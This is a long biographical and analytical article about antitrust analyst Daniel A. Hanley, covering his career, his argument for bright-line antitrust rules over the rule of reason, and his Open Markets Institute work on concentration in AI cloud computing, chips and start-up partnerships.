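# Daniel A. Hanley: antitrust lawyer and analyst at the Open Markets Institute

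## Education and the path to the Open Markets Institute, 2012 to 2020

Daniel A. Hanley is a senior legal analyst at the Open Markets Institute, a Washington nonprofit that campaigns against monopoly. He writes about antitrust law, which prohibits monopolisation, anticompetitive agreements and mergers that harm competition. He wants the law to rely on clear prohibitions and break-ups, whereas American courts now mostly weigh each case on its own facts. Since 2023 he has also helped the institute argue that a few technology companies are gaining control of artificial intelligence (AI) through cloud computing, chips and partnerships.

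Hanley still held the post in the autumn of 2026. Washington Monthly's author page, *Daniel A. Hanley*, gives his title above an article dated 7 October. In that article, *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) discussed the leading AI companies' call for an exemption from antitrust law. Harvard Law School's *The Role of Antitrust Law* (2026), the notice for his lunch talk that March, gives the same title.

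### Antitrust law and the consumer welfare standard

Federal antitrust law rests on three statutes. The Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements in restraint of trade, such as price-fixing between competitors, and makes it illegal to monopolise a market. A company breaks the law when it wins or keeps a monopoly by shutting rivals out rather than by selling something better, but being large or charging high prices is not illegal in itself. The Clayton Act of 1914 deals mainly with mergers, and bans those that may substantially lessen competition or tend to create a monopoly. The Federal Trade Commission Act, from the same year, bans "unfair methods of competition".

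Two federal bodies, the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), enforce these laws. The Department of Justice can also bring criminal charges against price-fixers. State attorneys general can sue as well, as can private companies and individuals, who can recover three times what they lost.

The statutes are so brief that judges have had to work out what they mean in practice, and their interpretation has changed. In the 1960s the Supreme Court read the Clayton Act strictly and stopped mergers between companies with modest market shares. Then a group of lawyers and economists with ties to the University of Chicago argued that antitrust had become misguided. The best known of them, Robert Bork, wrote in *The Antitrust Paradox* (1978) that the law's only proper aim was consumer welfare. Courts largely adopted this view, and since about 1980 they have applied the consumer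 welfare standard, judging business conduct mainly by its effects on consumers, such as changes in price and output.

Suppose two of a region's five hospital chains want to merge. Under the standard, the court asks how the merger would affect patients and their insurers, for example through higher prices or fewer services. The chains have a stronger case if they can show that the merger would cut costs and that patients would benefit from the savings. Courts have usually given little weight to other possible effects, such as weaker bargaining power for nurses or more influence for the chains in the state legislature.

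The standard is attractive because economists can estimate prices and output, which gives judges a firmer basis for decisions than their personal ideas of fairness. Under it, a company also can't easily use the courts to punish a rival for charging less. Defenders add that consumer welfare also includes quality and innovation.

The anti-monopoly movement, a loose group of lawyers, writers and campaigners, rejects the consumer welfare standard. They argue that the Congresses of 1890 and 1914 worried about big business's power over farmers, small traders and politics, as well as about prices. They also object to how the standard works in court. Forecasting prices requires expensive expert witnesses, each side hires its own, and a judge in doubt will tend to let the company proceed. Open Markets made this case in *Restoring Antimonopoly Through Bright-Line Rules*, an article listed on ProMarket's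 contributor page for Open Markets, which treated the consumer welfare approach as the main problem. A bright-line rule makes a defined practice illegal, or presumes it illegal, without weighing its effects in each case.

### From Connecticut to Alabama and back

Hanley earned a management degree in 2012 from the University of Connecticut, where he founded a chapter of Alpha Kappa Psi, a business fraternity. By his own account, his interest in antitrust began after graduation, when he joined Teach For America, which places recent graduates as teachers in poor districts, and went to Lowndes County in rural Alabama. In UConn Magazine's *Monopoly Busters*, an early 2021 interview with him and his colleague Jackie Filson, he said that he came to understand there how "monopolistic companies such as Walmart are destroying economic opportunities for individuals". He became curious about using antitrust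 law against dominant corporations and went to law school to pursue it.

He said little else about it. He didn't describe what Walmart had done in Lowndes County, and he was looking back from a job at an anti-monopoly organisation, which may have made such a story easier to tell. The choice of Walmart is still significant, because the company is known for low prices, which the consumer welfare standard favours. Anyone who thinks Walmart does serious harm probably has to look beyond prices, for example to wages or the effect on local shops.

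He returned to the University of Connecticut for his law degree, which he finished in 2019. He credits his teachers there Alexandra Lahav, James Kwak, Hillary Greene and Robert Langer with showing him antitrust concepts and how those concepts could "remedy broader social injustices."

His public work on the subject began while he was still a student. On 9 April 2017 he gave a talk titled "Market Consolidation: Presence, Effects and Recourse" at TEDxUConn, a local TED event. He was one of 13 speakers, and the first law student to appear there since the event began in 2013. According to UConn Today's *Student Daniel Hanley Gives TEDx Talk on Market Consolidation* (2017), he compared a market to an ecosystem, which thrives when it has many species. Using examples from an ordinary day, he said that people choose between two phone operating systems, three soft drink companies, two search engines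 and two computer operating systems. He argued that consolidation had narrowed the choice in each case and left people less room to buy according to their ethics. He warned that a lack of enforcement could lead to more consolidation.

This introduction for a general audience has a gap that a defender of the consumer welfare standard would notice at once, because a count of companies doesn't show that anyone is worse off. Two phone systems may compete hard, and there may be only two because customers preferred them to the others. The comparison with biodiversity assumes that more competitors make a market healthier, which is the claim that needs proof.

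The harm in the 2017 talk also fell on consumers, who had less to choose from. In the later UConn Magazine interview, Hanley described a wider range of harms. He said non-compete clauses, which bar workers from taking similar jobs elsewhere, were keeping healthcare workers from helping during the Covid-19 pandemic. He accused Amazon of copying products that other sellers listed on its marketplace and then placing its own versions first in the search results. He also said AT&T and Comcast had used their money to subvert Tennessee's plans to expand broadband, which he gave as an example of monopolies influencing state politics. Only the Amazon complaint fits comfortably under the consumer welfare standard. Non-compete clauses harm people as workers rather than as consumers, and lobbying is even further from what a court would measure under that standard.

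The summer after the talk, he went to Connecticut's Department of Consumer Protection on a Janet D. Steiger Fellowship. The American Bar Association awards these fellowships, named after a former head of the FTC, to law students who want to work in state consumer protection offices. Langer, one of the teachers Hanley credits, chaired the programme.

Hanley held three more internships before joining Open Markets, none with a published date. He worked for Judge Vanessa Lynne Bryant of the federal district court in Connecticut, according to an early biography, Competition Policy International's *Daniel A. Hanley*. His current staff page, the Open Markets Institute's *Our People » Daniel Hanley*, omits the judge and lists two advocacy groups, the American Antitrust Institute and the Institute for Local Self-Reliance. The first presses for stronger antitrust enforcement. The second campaigns for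 locally owned business and has long criticised Walmart and other chains.

Hanley's bar status is unconfirmed. His name is not in *Applicants Passing the July 2019 Connecticut Bar Examination* or in the state's lists for February 2020, October 2020 and February 2021, and his Tech Policy Press biography, *Daniel Hanley*, mentions his law degree but not bar admission. He may have qualified later or in another state.

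### The Open Markets Institute

Open Markets began as a programme inside New America, a Washington think tank. Barry Lynn, a former business journalist who had written two books on the dangers of concentrated industries, ran the programme. In June 2017 the European Commission fined Google €2.42 billion for favouring its own shopping service in search results. Lynn published a statement praising the decision and urging American enforcers to follow the Commission's example. This was awkward for New America because Google was a major donor and Eric Schmidt, then executive chairman of Google's parent company, had earlier chaired the think tank's board.

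That summer New America's president, Anne-Marie Slaughter, told Lynn that his team had to leave. Lynn blamed pressure from Google. Slaughter and Google both denied this, and Slaughter attributed the split to Lynn's failure to deal openly with his colleagues. Lynn took his team with him and set up the Open Markets Institute as a separate organisation. It is a nonprofit and asks the public for donations on its website. Lynn still speaks for it, and in September 2026 it published his condemnation of a settlement by state attorneys general who had sued to stop Paramount's takeover of Warner Brothers Discovery.

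The quarrel with Google is useful context for the institute's work on technology companies. Open Markets is an advocacy group with a settled view of monopoly, and its staff write to persuade. Some have gone on to hold power, including Lina Khan, who worked there before chairing the FTC from 2021 to 2025. The Department of Justice's papers from a roundtable on exemptions from antitrust law include a written submission she made for the institute.

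Sandeep Vaheesan, the legal director, leads the institute's legal research and advocacy. He too worked at the American Antitrust Institute, as the Open Markets Institute's *Our People » Sandeep Vaheesan* records, and was later a regulations counsel at the federal consumer finance agency. His job includes the amicus programme. An amicus brief is an argument that someone outside a lawsuit files to persuade the court. The institute's *Open Markets Files Amicus Brief Defending Congress’s Constitutional Authority* describes one such brief, on whether Congress may limit the president's power to remove members of the FTC. Vaheesan led it with the institute's policy counsel, Tara Pincock, and an outside lawyer.

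The institute also writes directly to agencies. Its *OMI Urges FTC to Crack Down on Surveillance Pricing*, from September 2026, concerns a letter about companies that use customer data to set prices. Much of the institute's other writing consists of reports, newspaper articles and newsletters.

Hanley's share of this is mostly writing. In its list of work from 2024 and 2025, the Open Markets Institute credits him with law papers, opinion articles and comments on court rulings. Several of the longer pieces have a co-author from another part of the organisation, such as its chief economist or its Europe director. That makes it harder to tell his views from his employer's, so his solo articles are the safest guide to what he thinks.

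### Arrival and changes of title

Hanley was on the Open Markets Institute staff by June 2020. That month, in *A Topology of Multisided Digital Platforms* (Hanley, 2020), an article for a law journal at his old university, he thanked Vaheesan and "the rest of the Open Markets Institute staff". He also thanked Kwak, his former teacher, for edits. His staff page gives no starting date, but he received his law degree in 2019, so he probably joined within about a year of graduating.

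The institute dates the UConn Magazine interview to February 2020, which can't be right. It most likely dates from February 2021. In the interview, Filson discusses antitrust remedies that the Biden administration could adopt without Congress, and Joe Biden took office in January 2021. She also says that a 2020 report on Amazon's surveillance of its workers, which Hanley co-wrote, came out "last September". The caption dates the photograph to "last December", which also fits February 2021. The interview is therefore not evidence that Hanley was at the institute at the start of 2020.

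Hanley's title has changed at least once. The Open Markets Institute's *A Topology of Multisided Digital Platforms*, which announced the June 2020 article, called him a policy analyst. Competition Policy International listed him as a "Reporter-Policy Analyst", which makes sense because the institute also did some journalism. For example, an April 2021 newsletter under Lynn's name included interviews about Apple's purchases of smaller companies, one of them with an economist who saw no general reason to ban such purchases.

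Hanley became a senior legal analyst no later than 2024. The institute used that title for a paper he published that September, and it also appears with a July 2024 article on Project Syndicate's author page, *Daniel A. Hanley*. ProMarket's *Daniel A. Hanley*, a page that lists an article about antitrust trends in 2026, still gives his older title of policy analyst, and the institute once called him a "senior reporter" in 2025.

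Around the time he joined the institute, Hanley started a newsletter in his own name. Reletter's directory entry, *Law and Power*, dates the newsletter to about six years ago and lists 63 issues, all free. In it he explains antitrust law to people outside the field, analyzes new court decisions and summarizes his longer papers. More recently he has added case briefs, each with a video lesson.

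## The case for clear rules in antitrust law, 2020 to 2024

Hanley's first long piece on technology companies began in the autumn of 2017 as a final assignment for Langer's class on state unfair trade practices. In June 2020 he published an expanded version as his law journal article on digital platforms. A platform here is a company that connects two groups, such as buyers and sellers. Hanley used Google, Apple, Facebook, Amazon and Microsoft as examples and sorted their behaviour by its purpose.

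Platform companies begin by gathering users. An extra user costs them almost nothing, and a service such as a social network becomes more useful as more people join. They then make it hard to leave, partly through design and partly through the data they hold. Once users can't easily leave, a platform can exploit its position, for example by copying the products of sellers who rely on it. Hanley argued that the consumer welfare standard misses much of this because it puts too little weight on market structure. He was mainly classifying conduct here rather than writing new law. He thought other reformers were proposing remedies before anyone had properly explained what the platforms were doing.

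### Amazon's warehouses

Three months later, in *Eyes Everywhere*, Hanley and Hubbard (2020) described Amazon's monitoring of its workers and proposed their own legal remedies. Sally Hubbard, a former assistant attorney general in New York, was then the institute's director of enforcement strategy. The two drew on press investigations, Amazon's patents and an interview with Hibaq Mohamed, who worked in an Amazon warehouse in Minneapolis.

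Warehouse workers carry scanners that tell them which item to fetch and count the seconds between tasks. Software warns those who fall behind and can dismiss them without a supervisor's input. Mohamed said that workers learned the required rate only when they received a warning, and that managers used cameras to find and separate workers who were organising. Amazon also combined more than two dozen variables to map which stores in its grocery chain, Whole Foods, were most likely to unionise. Amazon responded in Insurance Journal's *Amazon’s Worker Surveillance for Productivity, Safety May Also Curb Unions* (2020) that it offers slower workers "dedicated coaching to help them improve".

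The evidence of control is stronger than the evidence of harm. Hanley and Hubbard cite 189 calls to emergency services over mental health incidents at 46 warehouses between 2013 and 2018, but give no rate for similar workplaces. They do give a comparison for injuries, citing the Center for Investigative Reporting's finding that severe injuries at some Amazon warehouses were more than five times the industry average, but it's hard to tell how much of that comes from surveillance rather than heavy work at high speed.

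Most of their proposals concern labour law. Employers would need approval from state and federal agencies before monitoring staff, and the National Labor Relations Board, which oversees union rights, would ban monitoring that interferes with organising. Congress would let independent contractors unionise and would legalise strikes in support of workers at other companies. The FTC would ban non-compete clauses, along with contract terms that stop workers from suing as a group.

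Hanley and Hubbard also wanted a bright-line rule barring any company with 20% of a product or labour market from taking part in a merger. Amazon had bought 83 companies between 1998 and 2019 without a federal challenge, which they blamed on vague rules that leave agencies too much discretion. They expected companies to invest in their own operations if they couldn't buy rivals. As evidence, they pointed to 1948 to 1952, when the government enforced merger law strictly and companies spent under 3% of their investment on acquisitions.

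Mergers and scanners are linked only indirectly. The argument is that workers with few other employers to choose from will put up with more, and Hanley and Hubbard cite research that finds lower wages in concentrated labour markets. But a merger rule would not shrink a company that is already large, and the proposals on monitoring would affect Amazon's workers much sooner.

Hanley (2021) updated *Eyes Everywhere* with another year of evidence and noted that Amazon most heavily monitored its lowest-paid workers, most of them Black, brown or from other minorities. The update is in the record of a House Judiciary subcommittee hearing held that September.

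### How a rule-of-reason case works

In April 2021 Hanley extended the argument from mergers to antitrust law as a whole, in a Slate essay titled *How Antitrust Lost Its Bite*. His employer already held this position. An institute statement in Common Dreams (2022) dates its own call for bright-line rules to 2019, the year he finished law school. Hanley's contribution was to set out the case against the alternative, the rule of reason, which courts now apply to most business practices. Such a case usually runs as follows:

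1. The plaintiff proves that the practice harms competition. This normally means defining a market, showing that the defendant has power in it, and showing an effect such as higher prices or lower output.
2. The defendant offers a justification, such as lower costs or better service.
3. The plaintiff argues that the defendant could have achieved the same benefit in a less harmful way.
4. The judge or jury weighs the remaining harm against the benefit.

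Federal appeals courts disagree about whether the weighing is part of the test. *Rule or Reason?*, an article in the Notre Dame Law Review, notes that even courts that allow the weighing rarely do it, partly because judges are not economists and look for ways to avoid it.

Hanley cited a 2009 analysis in which defendants won 97% of rule-of-reason cases. He didn't name it, but it is almost certainly a study by the law professor Michael Carrier. Crane (2024), in *The Radical Challenge to the Antitrust Order*, cites Carrier's study for a defendant win rate above 99%. The two figures are consistent because 97% of Carrier's cases ended when the plaintiff failed to prove harm to competition, and defendants won most of the rest. The main obstacle for plaintiffs is therefore proving harm. Hanley blames the cost of economists, which dominant companies can afford more easily than the people who sue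 them.

Daniel Crane, a law professor at the University of Michigan, thinks the figure is misleading. Most of those cases involved restrictions that manufacturers put on their own dealers, such as minimum resale prices. He says these usually do not harm competition, in which case defendants should win. He adds that courts use much the same analysis for mergers and monopolisation, where plaintiffs do better. Federal agencies won 65% of the merger challenges they litigated between 2001 and 2020.

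That comparison has limits, because the agencies choose their cases and can afford experts. Defenders of the rule of reason don't deny the general pattern either. *Moving Beyond Caricature and Characterization* presents the modern test as structured and grounded in economics, but accepts that defendants win overwhelmingly. Hanley's claim that plaintiffs are very unlikely to win is therefore well supported, though the win rate alone can't show how many of them deserved to win.

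Hanley complained that a district judge had used the rule of reason to let the National Collegiate Athletic Association, which runs American college sport, cap athletes' compensation. The Supreme Court soon partly undercut this example. In June 2021 it unanimously upheld another part of the ruling, in which the judge had used the same rule to strike down limits on education-related benefits. The Court did not rule on the other limits.

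### The rules Hanley would restore

Some of Hanley's reasons for preferring clear rules don't depend on win rates. He sees antitrust as a way of dividing rights and duties among companies, workers and customers, and thinks elected legislators should make that division. His newsletter, *Law and Power*, has the same theme, and its description on Reletter includes "how the law distributes power in our society". With clear rules, companies also know in advance what they may do.

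In the Slate essay, Hanley presents antitrust history as a struggle between Congress and the courts. The Supreme Court adopted the rule of reason in the Standard Oil case of 1911, and Congress responded in 1914 with the Clayton Act. In 1930 the Court read that act's merger provision so narrowly that the government brought almost no merger cases for twenty years. Congress strengthened the provision in 1950 but again set no fixed rule. He concludes that vague statutes let judges substitute their own economic policy for that of Congress.

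Hanley admires older antitrust rules that set numerical thresholds. By his account, mergers that gave the companies more than 30% of a market were presumptively illegal, as were some exclusive contracts that closed off more than 23%. He wants Congress to restore such rules and go further, for example by banning non-compete clauses or keeping some companies out of certain lines of business, as the government did in 1956 when it barred AT&T from the computer industry.

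Hanley admits that judges created the old rules, which is hard to reconcile with his view that judges can't be trusted. Their origin explains why he wants the new rules in a statute, where courts would find them harder to remove. He also concedes that a badly written rule can do damage, citing mandatory minimum sentences for drug offences.

By January 2024 Hanley's language was harsher. *In Praise of Rules-Based Antitrust* (2024) called the rule of reason "a useless analytical tool" and argued that courts should abandon it. He would replace it with per se rules, which allow no defence, and presumptions, which treat a practice as illegal unless the company shows otherwise.

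### An exclusive contract under both tests

Suppose a company makes 70% of the ovens that American restaurants buy. It sells through independent dealers, and tells them it will stop supplying any dealer that stocks another company's ovens. The dealers who agree sell 40% of all restaurant ovens. A small rival that can no longer sell through those dealers sues.

Under the rule of reason, the rival hires an economist to show that restaurant ovens are a separate market. It must also show that it can't reach restaurants another way, such as online, and that the contracts have raised prices or kept better ovens off the market. The large company replies that it trains the dealers' staff and won't pay for training that helps them sell a competitor's ovens. The rival answers that the company could charge for the training. If both arguments have some merit, the court may have to weigh them, and the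 rival could be out of business by then.

Under a rule with a 23% limit, the rival has to prove that the contracts exist and cover 40% of the market. The contracts are then illegal, and the training makes no difference. If the rule were a presumption instead of a flat ban, the large company could still try to show that the contracts had not harmed competition, but it would bear the burden of proof and most of the cost.

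In an article for ProMarket, a publication on competition policy, Hanley wrote that dominant companies have repeatedly used exclusive deals since the Civil War to gain and protect power. A per se rule usually requires long experience of harm, and his history provides some evidence of that, at least for dominant companies. However, a history of monopolists provides little evidence of how many exclusive contracts were harmless or useful.

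### Market definition

The 40% in the oven case depends on how the court defines the market. If the court includes every kind of commercial cooking equipment, the contracts may cover only 15%, and a 23% limit would allow them. Bright-line rules based on market shares therefore still leave room for experts to dispute the market definition.

Hanley took up this problem in "De-Economizing Antitrust Law Starts with Market Definition", an April 2023 article for The Sling, an online publication on competition economics. The standard economic method of defining a market is to test whether, for example, a single seller of all restaurant ovens could profitably raise the price by about 5%. If too many restaurants would switch to other equipment, the market is wider than ovens. This test requires estimates of how customers would react, and opposing experts often produce very different ones. Courts also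 have an older method, from the Supreme Court's 1962 *Brown Shoe* decision, that relies on more ordinary evidence, such as whether people in the trade treat a product as distinct.

Platforms make the problem worse. In 2018 the Supreme Court decided that the market for American Express's card services had to include both shops and cardholders, so proof that shops paid higher fees was not enough. Newman (2026) found that the Court relied on six articles and one book, which it invoked 39 times, and that 13 of their 14 authors were microeconomists. Open Markets had filed a brief warning that nobody agreed on what a "two-sided" market was. Hanley cited the brief in his 2020 article, though he accepted there, for the sake of argument, that platforms differ from ordinary companies.

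### Refusals to deal and the Trinko decision

A refusal to deal occurs when a company won't supply or connect with a rival or customer. Most companies are free to refuse, but the difficult cases involve a monopolist that controls something others need, such as a bridge or a telephone network. In *Illuminating the Anti-Coercion Foundations of Refusals to Deal*, Hanley (2024) argued that the law had rested on a principle against coercion for more than a century, and that the Supreme Court had disregarded that principle since 2004.

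The Capitol Forum's *Reviving the Anti-Coercion Foundation of Refusals to Deal* (2024) records a conference call that October in which he went through the cases. In each, a powerful company used something others depended on to make them give way. In 1912 the Court acted against a group of railways that controlled the bridges, ferries and terminals at St Louis and set the terms on which others could enter the city. In the 1920s it ruled against Eastman Kodak, which had tried to buy a photographic dealer and, when the owners refused to sell, stopped supplying it on the same terms. A later case concerned a newspaper that turned away advertisers who also bought time on a local radio station.

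Hanley puts particular weight on a sentence from the 1919 *Colgate* decision. The Court recognised a trader's right to choose customers, but only "in the absence of any purpose to create or maintain a monopoly". Hanley reads this to mean that judges must ask why a monopolist refused to deal, as well as what it did.

*Verizon v. Trinko* (2004) arose from a law that required local telephone companies to open their networks to competitors. A law firm that was a customer of AT&T, one of those competitors, accused Verizon of giving rivals slow and inadequate access. The Supreme Court found no violation of antitrust law. Justice Antonin Scalia warned that mistaken rulings could discourage the competition the law is meant to protect, and noted that a regulator was already dealing with Verizon. He quoted *Colgate* without the words about monopoly. He also placed an earlier case, *Aspen Skiing*, near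 the outer limit of antitrust liability. In that case, the owner of three ski areas lost after it ended a joint ticket with the only other ski area in town.

Many lawyers took this to mean that plaintiffs could win only with facts very close to *Aspen Skiing*, including an earlier business relationship. Hanley disagrees, saying *Trinko* has "more rhetorical bark than legal bite". The Court did not overrule the older cases or set out a new test. He treats an earlier relationship as useful but unnecessary evidence of motive, and points to the *Otter Tail* case of the 1970s, in which a power company lost although it had never shared its lines with the towns that wanted access. He wants courts to consider again the company's purpose, its business reasons and the effect on everyone else who needs the resource.

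Hanley had some support from Michael Kades, a Justice Department official, who compared the law on refusals to deal to the Wizard of Oz, who sounds powerful but turns out to be a little old man behind a curtain. Hanley's best recent evidence was two appeals court rulings, against Comcast in 2020 and Duke Energy in 2024. Both revived claims that lower courts had dismissed, but neither found the company liable.

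*Trinko* still has more practical force than Hanley's phrase suggests. *The Antitrust Duty to Deal in the Age of Big Tech* (Hovenkamp, 2022) describes a doctrine that courts have substantially narrowed. Crane cites a 2021 ruling in which a federal judge rejected the FTC's challenge to Facebook's policy of denying rival apps access to its software. The judge accepted that such refusals can harm competition, but thought other considerations justified protecting them. Hanley himself advised plaintiffs to bring as much evidence as possible.

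### Criticism of fixed rules, and the replies

In the oven example, the training may have helped restaurants choose and use their equipment. A flat ban would end the training along with the harm to the rival. Manne (2021) made this objection in a reply to another advocate of bright-line rules, Ramsi Woodcock. Manne accepts that the rule of reason costs more and leaves companies less certain. But he calls it "faith-based policymaking" to ban a practice because plaintiffs struggle to prove harm. He argues that courts should ban a practice outright only once repeated cases have shown that it nearly always hurts consumers.

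In *Against Efforts to Simplify Antitrust*, Sullivan (2024) doubts that simpler rules would stay simple. He suspects that a clear rule can rarely replace a vague standard without changing the standard's aim, and that failed attempts leave the law more confusing.

Crane's objection is the most relevant to Hanley's own work. Crane argues that courts already use bright-line rules, and that several of them protect dominant companies. *Trinko*, for example, lets most refusals to deal stand without examining their effects. Judges under pressure to adopt more prohibitions might respond with more such protections, so Crane thinks reformers would do better to ask for wider use of the rule of reason. He adds that European authorities have been tougher on large technology companies while moving towards economic analysis of effects. He acknowledges, however, that Europe's newest technology laws work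 more like fixed rules.

Hanley's paper on refusals to deal fits Crane's advice surprisingly well. An inquiry into a monopolist's purpose, reasons and effects is closer to the rule of reason than to a fixed prohibition. He was probably writing for different readers. He wants Congress to pass clear rules, and in the meantime he wants plaintiffs to win under existing law.

His allies answer that case-by-case judgment also produces errors. Vaheesan (2026), in *Antitrust as Anti-Oligarch Policy*, says clear prohibitions would limit the discretion of judges and enforcers, though he warns that well-connected lobbyists could still defeat good laws in private. An essay in The Sling compares the old antitrust rules to speed limits. Speed limits restrict even drivers who could safely go faster, but most people accept them because the police can enforce them cheaply and evenly.

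The comparison works best where harmless cases are rare or the lost benefits are small. A ban on exclusive contracts would catch far fewer harmless deals if it applied only to dominant companies, because a ban on all companies would also catch many small manufacturers with no power to shut anyone out. The presumptions in Hanley's 2024 proposal would further reduce the risk of banning harmless deals, because the oven maker could keep its contracts if it proved that they did not harm competition. It would need an economist to prove this, but the small rival would no longer have to pay for one just to get its case started.

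## AI and cloud computing enter the work, 2023 to 2026

Hanley came to AI through his colleagues' report *AI in the Public Interest*, which the Open Markets Institute published in November 2023 and which credited him as a contributor. Barry Lynn, Max von Thun and Karina Montoya wrote the report, arguing that a handful of technology companies were using their existing monopolies to take control of AI. Von Thun directs the institute's work in Europe and its transatlantic partnerships. Montoya, a senior reporter and researcher there, has written about cloud computing, the computing power and storage that companies rent from large data centres. In a March 2024 article, she and a colleague, Courtney Radsch, examined how the cloud companies' power threatens investigative journalism, according to the institute's *A Year of Examining How to Prevent Big Tech From Controlling the Future of AI*.

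Hanley took a larger part the following year in *Stopping Big Tech from Becoming Big AI* (von Thun and Hanley, 2024), a study of competition in AI that Mozilla commissioned from the institute and credits to von Thun and Hanley. Mozilla had its own interest in the subject, since its Firefox browser competes with browsers from Google, Apple and Microsoft. The paper's footnotes give some idea of what Hanley contributed. They cite his 2020 article on platforms to support a passage on how a company's products reinforce one another, and a 2022 article of his on exclusive contracts to support one on partnerships. The long discussion of European merger law is closer to von Thun's job.

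That autumn the two summarised their case for general readers in *It's Not Too Late to Stop the Monopolization of AI* (von Thun and Hanley, 2024), published on Inequality.org. The article is the shortest statement of Hanley's views on AI.

### The argument for acting early

Von Thun and Hanley called the competition suggested by constant AI product launches "largely an illusion", because most of the companies selling those products depend on a few suppliers.

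Training an advanced model takes thousands of specialised chips, which most developers rent. In 2024 Amazon, Microsoft and Google together held about two-thirds of the cloud market, with Google a distant third. Nvidia designed roughly 80 to 95% of the most advanced chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactured a similar share. The technology giants also had their own models, large stores of private data and far more cash than any start-up, with Microsoft alone holding about $75 billion.

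They used that money to invest in start-ups that might have challenged them. Von Thun (2023), in *Monopoly Power Is the Elephant in the Room in the AI Debate*, described Amazon's deal with Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Amazon would invest up to $4 billion and receive a minority stake. Anthropic would build and run its models on Amazon's cloud, using Amazon's own chips, and would give Amazon's engineers privileged access to the models. Part of the investment would therefore return to Amazon as payment for computing. Microsoft had a larger deal with OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. It had invested $13 billion in the company, which had to use only Microsoft's cloud.

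The last step is to put AI into products that people already use. Google added its Gemini model to its search engine, Meta put chatbots into Facebook and Instagram, and Microsoft built an assistant called Copilot into its Office software. These companies can reach hundreds of millions of users with an update, while a start-up has to find its users one at a time. When people use an assistant, they also produce data that helps the company improve it, which attracts more users.

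Von Thun and Hanley concluded that governments should act while the market was young. They thought enforcers had waited to act on search and social networks until the monopolies were very hard to undo.

The evidence is strongest on who controlled chips and cloud computing. Von Thun and Hanley's argument about start-ups was partly a forecast that OpenAI would avoid competing hard with Microsoft and that Microsoft would avoid building rival models. Their main example was Microsoft's decision to retire Cortana, its voice assistant, after launching Copilot. But Microsoft might have retired Cortana anyway, because Copilot was better.

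Von Thun and Hanley cited a 2023 study on the risk of concentration in AI by Jai Vipra and Anton Korinek, who were also less certain about where the market was going. In October 2024, Vipra and Korinek described fierce competition among the makers of leading models. *Neural Network Effects*, a summary of that work from the Institute for New Economic Thinking, calls the market "incredibly dynamic" and raises the question of whether it will become as concentrated as digital platforms.

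### What they wanted governments to do

The most drastic proposal was to make the technology giants sell their cloud businesses. A company that owns both a cloud and an AI model can give its own model the newest chips or a lower price, while a cloud company without a model has less reason to favor one model over another. Von Thun and Hanley also suggested separating AI models from operating systems, and chips from cloud services.

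A sale would remove that conflict of interest, but the cloud market would remain just as concentrated because Amazon's cloud would have the same market share under a new owner. The new owner could also invest in an AI developer and favour it, so the proposal only works together with limits on partnerships.

Those limits are hard to enforce under merger law, which usually asks whether one company has gained control or influence over another, and whether the deal is large enough to review. Von Thun and Hanley described three attempts:

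- Germany's competition authority thought Microsoft had gained significant influence over OpenAI as early as 2019. It couldn't review the deal because OpenAI had done little business in Germany before 2023.
- The European Commission looked at Microsoft's hiring of the chief executive and most of the staff of Inflection AI, a start-up. It decided that this amounted to a merger, but one too small for it to review.
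- Britain's authority dropped its inquiry into Amazon and Anthropic because Anthropic's turnover was too low.

None of the three decided whether the deal harmed competition. Von Thun and Hanley wanted Europe to lower its test for control and merger authorities everywhere to count mass hiring and large transfers of data. They thought American law was better suited to such deals because the Clayton Act already covers the purchase of part of a company. They also pointed out that agencies could avoid the question of control by treating partnerships as anticompetitive agreements.

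Von Thun and Hanley's third remedy was to make cloud companies common carriers, which must serve everyone on fair and equal terms, as railways and telephone companies once had to. Today, a cloud company that owns part of an AI start-up can offer it new chips first, at a discount. As a common carrier, it would have to offer competing start-ups the same terms. Von Thun and Hanley expected such a rule to cancel existing preferential deals.

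The rule is harder to apply when chips are scarce, because someone has to decide who waits. Large customers also usually pay less per chip, so a regulator would have to judge which discounts are fair. A duty to charge "fair" prices leaves officials much more discretion than the rules Hanley normally prefers.

Von Thun and Hanley admitted that common carrier law was untested against companies such as Google and Microsoft. They saw a way forward in state courts, where Ohio's attorney general was suing to have Google declared a common carrier, and they disclosed that Open Markets had filed a brief supporting him. They also wrote that modern scholars agree that states can regulate Google and Microsoft this way. Their footnote gives little support for this claim about cloud computing, because it cites a single law professor and quotes a sentence about social media.

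They also made a more modest proposal, which would require cloud companies to let customers move their data to a competitor and use services from several providers together. This would help a start-up that wanted to leave its cloud provider, and it would not require anyone to set prices.

### Nvidia

Around spring 2025, Hanley commented on Nvidia for the Bloomberg article *How the AI Boom Created the Most Valuable Monopolies in History*. According to the institute, he said that Nvidia's bundling creates a "walled garden" that steers buyers to its own hardware and squeezes out competitors. At the time, Nvidia sold around 92% of the chips known as AI accelerators.

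Bundling means selling products together. Nvidia's chips come with CUDA, software developers use to write programs for them. A company that has spent years writing for CUDA would have to rewrite and retest much of its code to use another maker's chips, even cheaper ones. Von Thun and Hanley had already described CUDA as a significant barrier to competitors.

Customers may also choose CUDA because it is good, and a plaintiff would have to separate that from any unfair pressure. The claim would be easier to bring if Nvidia made customers buy one product to get another. If the plaintiff complained only that Nvidia refused to supply someone, or charged its favoured customers less, the *Trinko* decision would be an obstacle. A contributor to ProMarket wrote that plaintiffs must now show that a monopolist gave up profitable sales only to harm competitors. A judge may not share Hanley's less strict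 reading of *Trinko*.

Apple, one of the world's richest companies, designed its own modem to reduce its dependence on Qualcomm. A modem is the chip that connects a phone to the mobile network. According to the Open Markets Institute's summary, Hanley considered this real innovation, but thought it also showed how hard Qualcomm was to challenge and strengthened the case for antitrust enforcement.

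The Open Markets Institute's *The Corner Newsletter* (2026) noted in February that Google and Amazon, two of Nvidia's large customers, had both built successful AI chips, and concluded that Nvidia's monopoly "is not inevitable". It added that each company's chips were available only through its own cloud. A developer who used them to avoid Nvidia would therefore rely more on Google or Amazon.

### OpenAI and Anthropic since 2024

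The cloud market has changed little. Amazon held about 29% of it in the third quarter of 2025, Microsoft 20% and Google 13%, according to industry estimates. Their combined share was slightly less than the two-thirds that von Thun and Hanley reported. These shares cover all kinds of cloud computing, so they are only a rough guide to who supplies AI developers.

The description of OpenAI and Anthropic as co-opted has held up less well. *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners* (Ramzanali and Wheeler, 2026) named Anthropic, OpenAI and Google as the dominant builders of AI models, but not Microsoft or Amazon, which had put billions of dollars into OpenAI and Anthropic. A start-up controlled by its investors would be unlikely to overtake them. Microsoft was also developing models itself, and began testing a large one in August 2025.

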